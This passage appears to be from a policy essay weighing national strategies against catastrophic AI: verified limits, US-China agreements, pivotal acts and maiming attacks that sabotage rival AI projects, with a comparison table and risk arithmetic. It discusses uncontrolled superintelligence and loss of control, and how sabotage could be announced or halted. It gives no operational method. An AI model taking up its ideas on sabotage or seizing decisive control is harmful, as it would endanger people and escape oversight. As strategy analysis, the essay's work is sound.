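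None of this helps unless both countries want an agreement. A country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to give warning of its next step. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should use the threat of trade restrictions to obtain a mutual one. But terms generous enough for the country that is behind may require the leader to give up the advantage it was racing for.

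Arms control is also in a poor state. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) notes that the last binding arrangement for transparency about American and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired in February 2026. Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026).

### Compared with a pivotal act and a maiming attack

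When the gentler plans fail, most still leave something useful behind, but each could also make matters worse. Sabotaging a rival's AI project can also leave something useful, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting its dangers through talks and clear escalation ladders.

| Plan | What half-success leaves | What partial failure may provoke | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Rideout | Some sites and defences that survive an attack | An attack before the work is finished | It neither slows AI nor stops an uncontrolled one |
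| Mutual restraint and assurance | Resilience, even if the promises lapse | Mistrust, if spying looks like sabotage | It depends on gradual progress |
| Pivotal process | Better security, but gaps in any shutdown system | Retaliation for false alarms abroad | Nobody has described one that ends the danger |
| Verified limits | Some warning, and experience of inspection | Accusations, and attacks that use what inspectors learned | The leader may not want to join |
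| Maiming attack | A delay, and perhaps a warning | Retaliation, hardening and faster racing | The victim may not back down |
| Pivotal act | Little, if one surviving project is enough for disaster | Retaliation from several countries, or loss of control of the AI used | It needs a powerful AI that its makers can trust |

Supporters of stronger action can object that the table compares the wrong thing, because if one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, a plan that fails to prevent it leads to the same disaster even if it angers nobody. *The Hopium Wars* calls the competition between the West and China a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. On this view, better security and a partly working inspection system would be worth little if either side still finished.

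The objection is correct if disaster is nearly certain, but much weaker otherwise. Suppose five projects will each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 67%. A cooperative programme that halved each project's risk would lower it to 41%. If each project instead had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, halving that would lower the overall chance only from almost 100% to 95%.

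By the same calculation, partial force could reduce the risk more than its critics might expect. Destroying four of the five projects would lower the chance of catastrophe from 67% to 20%, if the attack changed nothing else. But if the attack frightened the last project into cutting corners and raised its risk to 45%, the result would be slightly worse than the cooperative programme's 41%. The risk would be higher still if any of the other four projects restarted, and these figures don't include the risk of war. When each project has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, destroying four of them still leaves a 90% chance, so partial force does little good either.

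Someone who expects near-certain disaster needs a plan that stops almost everyone, whether by force or by agreement. A strict worldwide halt would be nearly all-or-nothing, because a single successful cheat could undo it. It still has an advantage over a pivotal act, because governments can try something else if negotiations fail. That advantage shrinks if the negotiations take up the final year in which anything could have worked.

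One response is to prepare several options before choosing. A later RAND strategy called Freedom of Action does this, according to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). The United States would develop tools for verifying possible agreements, learn more about AI development at home and abroad, and write emergency plans. Most of this would be useful whatever leaders later chose, but keeping every option open costs money and can become an excuse for not choosing.

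### Making a partial attempt less harmful

Governments could also build safeguards into forceful plans, most obviously by preferring steps they can undo. For example, a country can reverse a suspension of chip shipments but not the bombing of a factory. For breaches of an AI agreement, Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or a suspension of access to markets. These give the other side a reason to comply again. But they work slowly, so a rival with a stockpile of chips might finish its project before they had much effect.

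Advance notice can save lives and make an attack look limited, as with Iran's missile attack on the American base in Qatar in 2025. Warning a laboratory before sabotaging it would do the attacker much more harm, because the staff could copy their models elsewhere and close off the intruder's access. A state could instead announce which activities it would act against and keep the method and timing secret. The target would then know what to avoid, but also when to start looking for intruders. Advance notice under an agreement could give away a laboratory's own secrets, since a series of declared training runs could reveal how fast it was working.

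Channels for talks would let an attacker explain its aims and confirm that an operation was over, and let a victim ask whether a strange fault was sabotage before retaliating. Even the CNAS report that caused anger in China recommended such channels, and in September 2026 AI was at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Talks carry little risk until one side has something to hide. An attacker that uses the channel to explain itself gives up deniability. If it lies instead and is caught, others may not believe it when it later proposes inspections.

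The ability to stop matters most when an operation goes wrong. An attacker that can halt its malware can limit damage to hospitals or third countries, and can offer to halt it in return for concessions. But defenders might find the off switch and use it themselves. In 2017 a security researcher stopped much of the spread of the WannaCry ransomware by triggering its off switch, at first without realising what it was. Pausing for approval after every step also gives leaders more chances to lose their nerve, so the attack could be discovered without having damaged its target.

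These drawbacks matter less for an attack meant as a warning, because the attacker wants the victim to understand it and doesn't need to destroy everything. A laboratory attempting a pivotal act could accept very few of them. Advance notice would let its targets hide their chips, a pause would let the survivors defend themselves, and reversible damage would not keep the targets from building dangerous AI.
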